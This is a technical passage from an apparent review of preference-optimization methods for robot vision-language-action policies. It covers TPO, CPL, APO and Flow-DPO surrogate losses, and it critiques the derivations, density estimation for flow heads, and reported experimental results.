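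Xu and colleagues' version of TPO also divides each trajectory's sum of log-ratios by its number of steps, while Zhang and colleagues leave the sum undivided. Dividing stops a long failed attempt from outweighing a short successful one, but the contributions of the shared starting state no longer cancel if the two attempts differ in length.

### Where luck enters the derivation

TPO's derivation doesn't hold in general when transitions are random, because there may be no policy that produces the optimal distribution of trajectories it uses. The formula for that distribution takes the reference policy's trajectories and makes those with high rewards more likely. Some of them got a high reward by luck, for example when a cup wobbled but stayed upright, and a policy can't change how often the cup falls after a given action. The transition probabilities do cancel from the ratio of trajectory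 probabilities, but that happens in a later step and doesn't fix the problem.

The correct relation averages over the possible next states. With $V^*(s)$ again standing for the best penalized reward still obtainable from state $s$, it is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - V^*(s_t).$$

Adding this up over an attempt and solving for the total reward gives

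$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big).$$

The first two terms are those Rafailov and colleagues derived for text. The last sum measures luck, and is positive when the next states are better than expected and negative when they are worse. In text, the sum is zero because every next state is certain. On a robot, luck differs between two attempts, and that difference stays in the comparison even if both start from the same state.

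A one-step example shows the size of the problem. A robot can grasp a cup carefully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or hastily, which succeeds 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for lifting the cup and 0 for knocking it over. The reference policy uses each grasp half the time, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Attempt | Optimal log-ratio | Starting value | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, lifts the cup | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1 |
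| Careful, knocks it over | 0.14 | 0.66 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Hasty, lifts the cup | −0.16 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hasty, knocks it over | −0.16 | 0.66 | −0.50 | 0 |

Suppose a developer pairs a hasty grasp that worked with a careful one that failed. The starting values cancel, and the careful grasp has the higher optimal log-ratio by 0.30. But the hasty attempt was luckier by 1.30, so the hasty attempt's reward is higher by 1. TPO has no term for luck, so it makes the hasty grasp more likely.

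If the developer pairs many careful attempts with hasty ones and keeps the pairs in which only one succeeded, the careful attempt succeeds in four out of five of them. TPO then favours the careful grasp, but too strongly, fitting a log-ratio gap of $\log 4 = 1.39$ instead of 0.30. With a single pair, as GRAPE had for each real-robot task, one lucky hasty grasp can make TPO favour the hasty grasp instead.

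When luck decides the outcome, TPO also penalizes later actions. If both attempts use the same grasp but the cup falls in only one, the log-ratios of the grasp cancel, so TPO can change only the probabilities of actions before or after it. TPO lowers the probability of everything the robot did after the cup fell, including sensible attempts to pick it up again.

Researchers who train language models to act in several steps face the same difficulty. *SDPO* (2025) points out that an earlier method, ETO, extended DPO to whole interactions without rigorous proof. ETO's loss has the same form as TPO's. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), Shi, Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to the normalizing constant, which depends on the current state and so changes from step to step. They penalize changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of state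 and action, which makes the constant the same for all states. The constant still appears once per step, so they normalize by trajectory length to cancel it. They concede that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in a changing environment, and they present theirs as a good approximation. *SDPO* also disputes part of their derivation.

The luck term hardly matters for some tasks, such as solving mathematics problems by running code, because an interpreter nearly always returns the same output for the same program. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared whole trajectories of language models on this task. Their loss skips the text that the interpreter returns and scores only what the model wrote. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K.

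### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The summed log-ratios are easier to justify if preferences reflect something other than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge behaviour by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best available. Suppose a robot moves towards its goal in one short clip and away from it in another, and both clips end before it gets there. If the only reward comes at the goal, both clips have a reward of zero, and the usual total-reward model predicts that people choose between them at random. The regret model predicts that people prefer the clip where the robot moves towards the goal. In the paper's experiments, the regret model also predicted real human preferences better than the total-reward model did.

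Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a training loss, CPL. They measure a decision by its optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$, the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the value of acting optimally there. Regret is the negative of the advantage. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the model is

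$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and the $\sigma$ before the large bracket is the logistic function. In the version with a reference policy, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses, the advantage is simply a scaled log-ratio:

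$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Inserting this into the model and setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta$ gives the TPO loss. This time no terms have to cancel, because the advantage already averages over the possible next states and the value of the starting state doesn't appear. The two segments can therefore start in different states. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences of this kind, their loss recovers the optimal policy even when transitions are random. They also show that DPO is the special case where each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

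However, CPL relies on the stronger assumption that labels follow the regret model. In the cup example, a judge who follows this model compares the values in the log-ratio column and tends to prefer the careful grasp even when it knocks the cup over. An automatic success check always ranks the attempt that lifted the cup higher. GRAPE's score depends heavily on success, so CPL's proof doesn't apply to it. GRAPE's stage costs come a little closer to judging decisions, because they give credit for a good approach even when the attempt fails.

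Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They used 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time, and labeled them using an expert policy's regret estimates, so the labels matched the theory by design. With the simulator's state as input and one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward function. With images as input and equally few comparisons, the two methods performed about equally. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as the other method and had fewer than a quarter as many parameters.

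Results with real human labels were less consistent. On simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, CPL scored 109.1 on one dataset, where an earlier method scored 86.7, but only 48.3 on another, where the earlier method scored 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed fixed rules that don't fit the regret model. None of these experiments used a VLA.

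Shi and colleagues point out that CPL requires segments of equal length, which rules out comparing a quick success with a slow failure. CPL's loss, like DPO's, can also stay the same while the policy shifts probability to actions outside the data. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving rejected segments less weight, so that the loss falls when the policy makes the recorded actions more likely overall.

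### Comparing one stage at a time

Shorter segments also make it easier to identify the action that caused a failure. Xu and colleagues divide each attempt into stages by fixed rules. In a pick-and-place task, reaching ends when the gripper touches the object, grasping ends when the object leaves the table, and moving ends when the object is close to its destination. Their version of TPO compares the same stage in two attempts, provided that the robot completed the previous stage. If the robot reaches well but then fumbles the grasp, training no longer lowers the probability of its reaching movements.

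These pairs rarely start from the same state. For example, two robots that have both picked up a cup may hold it at different angles and heights. DPO's usual derivation therefore doesn't apply, but the regret model could justify the comparison if the labels reflect good decisions.

Stage-level pairs raised OpenVLA's average success rate on the four Simpler-Env tasks from 43.9% with GRAPE to 51.6%, and π0.5's from 53.6% to 60.5%. On four ManiSkill tasks, the gains were 2.8 points for OpenVLA and 5.1 for π0.5. More than half of OpenVLA's improvement on Simpler-Env came from block stacking, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. Stacking requires a precise grasp and placement, so it should benefit most from feedback on separate stages.

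Xu and colleagues also subtract a stage cost, such as the average distance between gripper and object, from each segment's score. This probably contributes less than they suggest. The cost comes from the recorded attempt, so changing the policy can't reduce it, and it affects only how strongly DPO weights the pair. Unexpectedly, the clearest comparisons produce the smallest updates, because when the preferred stage has a much lower cost than the rejected one, the margin is already large before training begins. With $\beta = 1$, a cost difference that adds 1 to the score margin reduces the starting weight from 0.50 to 0.27.

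### Learning from the moment a person takes over

Xia and colleagues' action preference optimization (APO), which one version of the paper calls HAPO, uses human interventions to label actions instead of collecting pairs. A person watches the robot work and takes control with a hand-held device when it gets into trouble. The person's corrections and most of the robot's own actions count as desirable, while the last ten actions before the takeover count as undesirable.

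The ten-action rule is a guess about when the mistake happened. At 20 actions per second, the rate of the paper's real-robot demonstrations, it covers half a second. If the robot picked up a part crookedly and the person stepped in only when it wouldn't fit, the rule labels the insertion undesirable and the bad grasp desirable. Bad luck can also trigger a takeover, but it then affects only ten labels, rather than the whole attempt.

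APO uses a KTO-style loss, which needs only a good or bad label for each action. The reference policy is the model at the start of each round of deployment and training. Each training batch is half expert actions, a quarter human corrections and a quarter failures. The loss doesn't penalize the gripper token of an undesirable action, because the gripper was often in the right position even when the arm was not.

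APO differs from plain KTO in its weights, which compensate for the mismatch between token probability and motion error. For each action $i$ in a batch, APO decodes the policy's prediction and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded action. It then computes

$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i},$$

where $\lambda_D$ is the weight of a desirable action and $\lambda_U$ that of an undesirable one. Suppose a batch has four actions with errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 mm, and both constants are 2. A desirable action gets a weight of 0.22 if the policy misses it by 0.5 mm and 0.63 if it misses by 2 mm. For an undesirable action the weights are 0.78 and 0.37. The policy therefore learns most from good actions that it gets wrong and from bad actions that it would almost repeat.

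This solves part of the mismatch, because a near miss on a good action now has little influence. For a bad action, however, the loss still lowers the probability of the exact recorded tokens, although the neighbouring bins would probably fail too. The $w_i$ always add up to one, so each is smaller in a larger batch. This reduces the weight of good actions and increases that of bad ones unless the developer adjusts the constants.

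### What the APO experiments compare

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations for four simulated RoboMimic tasks, then collected 50 trajectories per task with human interventions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Base policy | DPO | TPO | KTO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 44 | 52 | 54 | 48 | 60 |
| Stack three | 46 | 46 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Three-piece assembly | 44 | 28 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
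| Square | 28 | 22 | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Reported mean | 40.5 | 37.0 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |

Two methods that imitate the corrections, without using the failures as negative examples, scored 39.0% and 39.5%, slightly below the base policy.

The comparison between KTO and APO is an ablation of the motion-error weights. The paper reports a gap of 4.5 points, using a KTO average of 43.5%, but KTO's four scores average 44.5%, so the gap is 3.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from the coffee task, and the two methods tie on two others. With the 50 trials per task that the paper describes, or 200 per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment can't establish that the weights help. APO's 7.5-point lead over the base policy is more suggestive, but it is still only about 1.5 standard errors.

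DPO's rejected actions were synthetic, so its low score doesn't show that its objective is unsuitable for robots. Xia and colleagues made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base model's predicted actions. This gives DPO two actions for the same observation, which its derivation requires, but nobody checked whether the noisy action would have failed. Small noise may turn a good movement into an equally good one in the next bin, which DPO then suppresses. Large noise produces movements that the policy would hardly ever make, so the policy learns little from rejecting them.

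Xia and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of real errors. The KTO and TPO baselines learned from real failures, so the methods in the table differ in data as well as loss. A fairer test would save a simulator's state shortly before a failure, try several of the policy's own actions from there, and train DPO with the successful ones as preferred and the failed ones as rejected. Among methods for flow heads, FlowPRO collects pairs by rolling the robot back, and DEFLECT builds them from timestamps.

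The reference policy seems to preserve existing skills. In another experiment, the researchers changed the position, background or texture in three tasks and trained on 20 new intervention trajectories and 20 old demonstrations. APO raised average success in the changed scenes from 21.3% to 28.0%. On the original tasks, APO succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the base policy and about 30% for the two imitation methods.

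APO also raised the success rate of the FAST version of π0, from 68% to 76% on the coffee task and from 64% to 74% on stacking, while TPO reduced it to 48% and 52%. Some predicted token strings didn't decode to a valid movement, so their motion error couldn't be measured. Xia and colleagues gave those samples a weight of 1, which pushes the model towards valid strings.

In the main real-robot test, OpenVLA had to pick up a square part and fit it onto a stick. The researchers trained the base model on 100 demonstrations and collected 20 trajectories with interventions. They tested each method 20 times in the familiar setting and 20 times in each of three altered settings.

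| Method | Familiar | New position | New background | New texture | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 25 |
| TPO | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% | 36 |
| APO | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% | 45 |

APO succeeded 20 more times than the base policy, a difference that is hard to explain by chance during testing. It succeeded nine more times than TPO, which could be chance, although APO did better in all four settings.

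## Diffusion and flow action heads and their missing likelihood

DPO, KTO and PPO need the probability of an action. A flow head defines a probability density over actions, but calculating it exactly takes at least a thousand times as much computation as generating the action.

### From noise to an action chunk

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach a flow head with 300 million parameters to a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The head outputs a chunk of 50 actions at once. For each training example, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws random noise $z$ of the same size from a standard normal distribution, picks a flow time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

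$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau) z.$$

As $\tau$ rises, the mixture moves from the noise to the demonstration with velocity $a - z$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the flow time and the observation $o$, and learns this velocity by regression:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2.$$

If a demonstrated movement is 0.5 and the noise is −1.1, the mixture at $\tau = 0.25$ is −0.7 and the target velocity is 1.6. (*π0* prints the target with the opposite sign, which contradicts its sampling rule. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints it as above.) Other pairs of noise and demonstration also pass through −0.7 at that time, so the network learns the average of their velocities.

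To generate a chunk, the head starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1:

$$a_{\tau+0.1} = a_\tau + 0.1\, v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, o).$$

This is Euler's method for following a velocity field. The large backbone processes the images and instruction only once, and the ten passes through the flow head take 27 ms on a consumer graphics card.

Diffusion heads also turn noise into actions step by step. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict the noise in a corrupted action chunk. The sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. They trained with 100 noise levels, but on real robots they used DDIM, a faster sampler that took ten steps and 0.1 seconds per chunk.

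### Why designers chose these heads

A diffusion or flow head can turn different noise into different routes around an obstacle, whereas a regression network averages the demonstrated routes. It also generates the whole chunk jointly, so the actions can all follow one route. Separate predictions for each time step could alternate between routes and make the arm jitter. Flow heads suit fast control, and Black and colleagues ran theirs on robots that take 50 actions per second. Chi and colleagues measured an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks with a diffusion policy.

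The ability to represent several routes may explain less of this success than designers expected. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow and regression policies with the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks. Regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly on those that required high precision. Replacing a flow policy's random sample with the average of 64 samples reduced success only from 97% to 95% on a block-pushing task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. If the policy had been choosing between distinct routes, averaging them should have lowered success much more. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies to adding noise during training and refining the output in several supervised steps. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) also found few situations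 with several distinct valid actions in standard simulated benchmarks.

These findings also matter for collecting preferences, because if a policy produces nearly the same action chunk whatever noise it starts from, two samples from one scene will rarely differ enough for a useful comparison.

### The exact density

A flow changes the density of samples as it moves them. Where it squeezes samples together, the density rises. Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FFJORD*, use this to compute the log-density of an output. In the notation above, it is

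$$\log p_\theta(a \mid o) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, o)\, d\tau,$$

where $p_0$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the noise that the flow turns into $a$. In this formula, $a_\tau$ follows the learned flow, not the straight mixture from training. The divergence $\nabla \cdot v_\theta$ adds up, over all dimensions, how fast each component of the velocity changes with its own coordinate. It is negative where the flow squeezes samples together. To score a recorded action, the software runs the flow backwards from $a$ to $z$ and adds up the divergence along the way.

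The calculation is possible by hand for a single movement. Suppose demonstrations of the movement follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. At time $\tau$, the mixture of noise and demonstration has mean $0.5\tau$ and variance $\sigma_\tau^2 = (1-\tau)^2 + 0.01\tau^2$, and a perfectly trained network would learn the velocity

$$v(x,\tau) = 0.5 + \frac{\sigma_\tau'}{\sigma_\tau}\,(x - 0.5\tau),$$

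where $\sigma_\tau'$ is the rate at which the standard deviation changes. The first term moves the centre from 0 to 0.5, and the second shrinks the spread from 1 to 0.1. The divergence is $\sigma_\tau'/\sigma_\tau$, which is the derivative of $\log \sigma_\tau$, so its integral is $\log 0.1 - \log 1 = -2.303$.

This flow turns noise $z$ into the movement $0.5 + 0.1z$. A movement of 0.7 therefore comes from $z = 2$, where the log-density of the noise is −2.919. Subtracting −2.303 gives −0.616, the log-density of 0.7 under the original distribution. At the centre, 0.5, the log-density is 1.384. A log-density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

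### The cost for a two-armed robot

A robot with two arms and a moving base might need 20 numbers per action, or 1,000 for a chunk of 50 actions. Computing the exact divergence for that chunk takes about 1,000 derivative passes at every integration step, one for each dimension. According to Grathwohl and colleagues, each pass takes roughly as much computation as evaluating the network.

DPO requires the log-densities of two actions under two models. For one preference pair, that takes 40,000 derivative passes with ten integration steps and 400,000 with 100. If each pass takes 2.7 ms, as one pass through π0's flow head does, running them one after another takes about 2 minutes with ten steps and 18 minutes with 100. Running them in parallel is faster but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Developers can store the frozen reference model's results, but they must recompute the trained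 model's results after every update and also differentiate them with respect to the network's weights.

Researchers working on flow VLAs have therefore mostly avoided the exact formula. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) says it requires too much computation for DPO, and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says the corresponding PPO ratio is computationally infeasible for training on new attempts. Both papers use the flow training loss instead.

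### Estimating the divergence with a random probe

Hutchinson's estimator replaces the 1,000 derivative passes with one. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to the action, and let $u$ be a random vector, called a probe, whose entries are independently +1 or −1. Then

$$\nabla \cdot v_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[u^\top J u\big].$$

If a two-dimensional flow has a Jacobian $J$ with −0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0.3 in the other two, its true divergence is −1. The probe $(1, 1)$ gives an estimate of −0.4 and the probe $(1, -1)$ gives −1.6. Each is off by 0.6, but their average is correct. With one probe per step, a DPO pair needs 40 derivative passes for ten integration steps, or 400 for 100 steps.

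The error comes from the off-diagonal entries of $J$, and a large chunk has many of them. If $J$ is a symmetric matrix with 1,000 rows and every off-diagonal entry is 0.01, an estimate from one probe has a standard error of about 14. Grathwohl and colleagues keep the same probe throughout an integration, so the errors at different steps don't average out. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 14 in one log-density would shift DPO's margin by 1.4. Averaging 100 probes would reduce the error tenfold but take 100 times as much computation. Using the same probe for the trained and reference models takes less computation. Their errors then cancel completely at the start of training, when the models are identical, and partly after that.

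One probe can be good enough in small action spaces, though a 1,000-number chunk is a much harder case. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) compared one probe with the exact divergence on a simulated walking robot with six-dimensional actions. The average score was 5,283 with the probe and 5,316 with the exact divergence, a negligible difference given how much results varied between training runs. Training took 171 minutes with the probe and 258 minutes with the exact divergence.

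Even a log-density estimate that is right on average can bias training. *Neural Networks with Cheap Differential Operators* (2019) points out that an unbiased estimate doesn't stay unbiased inside a nonlinear objective, and both DPO's logistic function and PPO's ratio are nonlinear. For example, a DPO pair with a true margin of 2 should have a weight of 0.12. If noise makes the estimated margin 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the average weight is 0.26, so training gives a preference that the policy already satisfies more than twice the weight it should.

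### Ten steps can move a robot but misjudge the density

The one-dimensional example also shows the error from using few integration steps. The table compares the exact log-densities with two ten-step results. One is an estimate made by running Euler's method backwards from the action. The other, in the last row, describes the movements that ten forward steps actually produce.

| Calculation | Movement of 0.5 | Movement of 0.7 | Difference |
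|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | 1.38 | −0.62 | 2.00 |
| Ten-step estimate | 1.19 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Ten-step sampler | 1.87 | −3.38 | 5.25 |

Ten forward steps shrink the spread to 0.062 instead of 0.1, so the sampler almost never produces 0.7, while the estimate makes 0.7 look fairly likely. With 100 steps, the differences are 1.83 for the estimate and 2.19 for the sampler, much closer to the exact 2.00. More generally, as *Ground Your Steps* (2026) describes, the same network defines a different generator for each choice of integration steps. Developers therefore also have to decide which generator's density they want.

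DPO compares the same action under two models, so some of the error cancels. But in this example, if training moves only the centre of the distribution, the ten-step estimate of the log-ratio is only 38% of the exact value. A larger $\beta$ would correct this in one dimension, but in a real action chunk the error would differ between dimensions, so no single $\beta$ would correct all of them.

*Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that accurate likelihoods usually take 100 to 1,000 network evaluations and that ten or fewer give vastly inaccurate results. Its experiments are on images, but Chen and colleagues also consider the exact formula inaccurate for VLAs when it is computed with few steps.

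Few steps are much less of a problem for control. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) compared one step with the usual four to ten in six flow VLAs and a smaller policy. Of 36 simulated comparisons, 23 showed equivalent performance, four favoured several steps, two favoured one step and seven were inconclusive. In the one-dimensional example, a single step always lands on 0.5, which is a sensible movement, but a sampler with only one possible output has no density. Real policies keep some variety with one step, but less of it. On a task with 24 valid routes, the VLA π0.5 successfully completed 19 of them with several steps and 8 with one, while its success rate stayed similar.

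A network can also learn to predict the accumulated divergence. Ai and colleagues add an output for it and obtain accurate image likelihoods in a few steps. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a separate network to predict the average divergence of a control policy and reports accurate likelihoods with 5% more training time. If this works for large action chunks, the computation required by the exact formula may no longer be a reason to avoid likelihoods.

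### One random draw and no later choices

A second obstacle for reinforcement learning is that the usual flow sampler is random only in its starting noise. A language model makes a random choice at every token, and PPO can make each choice more or less likely. The flow sampler's starting noise comes from a fixed distribution, so its probability is the same under the old and new policies. Training changes the ten steps that follow, but once the noise is drawn, each step has only one possible outcome, so PPO has no alternatives to reinforce.

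Deterministic sampling still allows some exploration, because a new draw of noise can produce a different chunk. Chen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that it precludes exploration. According to *MARS Policy* (2026), this random start enables a flow policy to find several valid paths. But the robot can explore only movements that the current policy already produces from some noise. Some reinforcement learning methods therefore add noise at every sampling step, which gives each step a computable probability. Diffusion samplers that already add fresh noise have such probabilities without this change, whereas DDIM in its usual form does not.

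Deterministic sampling is not a problem for DPO in itself, because DPO needs only the density of the finished chunk.

### Regression and discrete-diffusion heads

A regression head outputs one chunk for each observation and defines no distribution over chunks, so a developer has to add a distribution. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the predicted chunk as the mean of a normal distribution with a learned standard deviation for each dimension. PPO can then compute its probability ratio directly. Unlike a binned token's probability, this log-density falls steadily as the motion error grows.

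The log-density falls faster with distance from the mean when the standard deviation is smaller. Pang and colleagues start with a standard deviation of about 0.004 on one task and 0.05 on another, to suit the scale of the actions. An action 0.05 from the mean in one dimension lowers the log-density by 75 with the first value and by 0.5 with the second. A single normal distribution also can't represent two separate routes.

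Discrete-diffusion heads generate action tokens, but not from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) starts with every token masked and fills in several at a time over a few rounds, choosing the order as it goes. It can also mask a token again and revise it. The probability of each individual choice is easy to compute, but the same finished chunk can result from many orders, and its probability is the total across all of them. For 56 tokens filled in one at a time, there are about $7 \times 10^{74}$ possible orders. The model may strongly favour some of these. *Fast-dVLA* (2026) found that one such model, Dream-VLA, tends to fill in earlier actions first.

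*dVLA-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the sequence of steps that fill in the action tokens, instead of to the finished chunk. The tokens still come from bins or compressed tokenizers, so even an exact probability would not measure motion error.

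## Using the flow training loss in place of a likelihood

Scoring one preference pair with the exact density formula can take tens of thousands of derivative passes through a flow head. Computing the head's training loss on an action takes only one ordinary pass per random draw. Many researchers therefore replace the log-likelihood in DPO or PPO with the negative of that loss, which serves as a surrogate likelihood. Training with the surrogate can improve a robot policy, even though it can be far from the true log-likelihood.

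### From a bound to a preference loss

A flow head's training loss on an action is small when the head can point from noisy versions of that action back to it. A head that does this well for one action and poorly for another will usually generate the first more often. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, give the mathematical version of this idea. With a suitable weight on each noise level, the loss $L_\theta(a)$ equals a constant minus the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. If $D_\theta(a) \geq 0$ is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, then

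$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = c - L_\theta(a) + D_\theta(a).$$

Subtracting the same equation for the reference policy gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)} = L_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - L_\theta(a) + D_\theta(a) - D_{\mathrm{ref}}(a).$$

The surrogate keeps the two losses and drops the two gaps, so it gives the right log-ratio only if training leaves the gap unchanged.

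Diffusion-DPO, a preference method for image generators, puts this difference of losses into the DPO formula, using the squared error in predicting the noise as the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to flow models in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and named the result Flow-DPO. In the notation of the previous section, the noise in a mixture $a_\tau$ equals $a_\tau - \tau(a - z)$, so an error in the velocity causes an error $\tau$ times as large in the noise. Rewriting the Diffusion-DPO loss in terms of velocity therefore multiplies $\beta$ by $\tau^2$.

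Liu and colleagues got better results after deleting that factor, which leaves $\beta$ constant. They trained both versions on pairs ranked by a reward model, then used the same reward model to compare each version's videos with the original model's. On one set of prompts, videos from the constant-$\beta$ version matched the text better in 68% of comparisons, compared with 28% for the version that kept the factor. The researchers suspect that a varying $\beta$ trains the noise levels unevenly. The better version of Flow-DPO is therefore further from the bound that motivated the method.

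The robot papers below also use a constant $\beta$. For one draw of noise $z$ and flow time $\tau$, let

$$e_\theta(a) = \big\| v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2$$

be the flow head's squared error on action $a$. The loss for a preferred action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[e_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w) - e_\theta(a_w)\big] - \beta\big[e_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_l) - e_\theta(a_l)\big]\Big).$$

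Each pair of square brackets contains a surrogate log-ratio. Training lowers the error on the preferred action and raises it on the rejected one, relative to the reference model. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simplified form of the loss can be unbounded below, because the error on the rejected action can rise without limit. The next section discusses this risk.

Values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across papers because some implementations sum the squared errors over a chunk and others average them. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, averaging makes the margin 350 times smaller, so $\beta$ would have to be 350 times larger to have the same effect.

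### Why both actions and both models share the noise

The error $e_\theta(a)$ often depends more on the random draw than on the model. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, the demonstrated movements follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. At $\tau = 0.9$, a perfectly trained head has a squared error of about $0.25z^2$ on a movement of 0.5. This error is 0.06 for $z = 0.5$ and 0.99 for $z = 2$.

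If the trained and reference models used separate noise, two identical models would seem to differ. In the example, the difference between their errors would have a standard deviation of 0.49. With shared noise, the difference is zero, as it should be before training begins.

Using the same noise for both actions also makes the margin less variable. Suppose a person prefers a movement of 0.45 to one of 0.55, and training shifts the centre of the distribution from 0.50 to 0.48. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.9$, shared noise gives a margin of 0.12 on every draw, because its effects on the two actions cancel. With separate noise for each action, the margin would have a standard deviation of 0.16 and the wrong sign in about a fifth of draws.

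The margin also depends on the flow time. The same shift produces a margin of only 0.004 at $\tau = 0$, so scoring the two actions at different flow times would mix a strong signal with a weak one. In a real network, the noise cancels less completely because training changes more than the centre of the distribution.

### CrossVLA's missing gain

In *CrossVLA*, Liu applied this loss to π0.5, averaging the error over four flow times spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bound contains a weighting factor, which Liu folded into $\beta$. But that factor varies with the action, the noise and the flow time, so a constant can't replace it exactly.

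The training data had about 200 pairs of chunks for each LIBERO suite. Liu sampled chunks from the SFT model and added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation rising from 0.1 to 0.4. As in Xia and colleagues' DPO baseline, the noise doesn't ensure that the rejected action would make the robot fail.

The paper reports that DPO raised average LIBERO success by 1.15 points, from 96.85% to 98.0%. The 96.85% comes from published results for the SFT model. Liu also tested the SFT model directly, with scores shown in the middle column.

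| Suite | Published SFT | Liu's test of SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Mean | 96.85% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Liu's own tests show no gain on any suite. The SFT model failed in only four of its 200 attempts, so there was almost no room for improvement. Each score comes from 50 attempts with the same random seed. The result suggests that 500 steps of training with the surrogate did no visible harm, but it doesn't show that the preference signal was useful, or even that the policy changed much.

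The paper reports much larger gains for OpenVLA, but these aren't evidence for the surrogate because OpenVLA's action tokens have exact probabilities. DPO raised OpenVLA's average from 62.75% to 73.2%, which is still below the published SFT average of 76.5%. Liu attributes the low baseline to sampling settings that made the model's choices more random than in the original tests.

The baseline also comes from one test seed, while the 73.2% is an average over three. Results varied a lot by seed. One DPO-trained model succeeded in 62% of attempts on the Object suite with the baseline's seed and in 75% with two others. With the baseline's seed alone, that version of DPO averaged 67.5% across the four suites, 4.75 points above the baseline.

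### DEFLECT and delayed actions

Many robots keep moving while the VLA computes the next chunk. By the time the chunk is ready, the scene may have changed, so a robot reaching for a cup on a conveyor belt may aim at the cup's old position. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the surrogate loss to make policies more robust to this delay.

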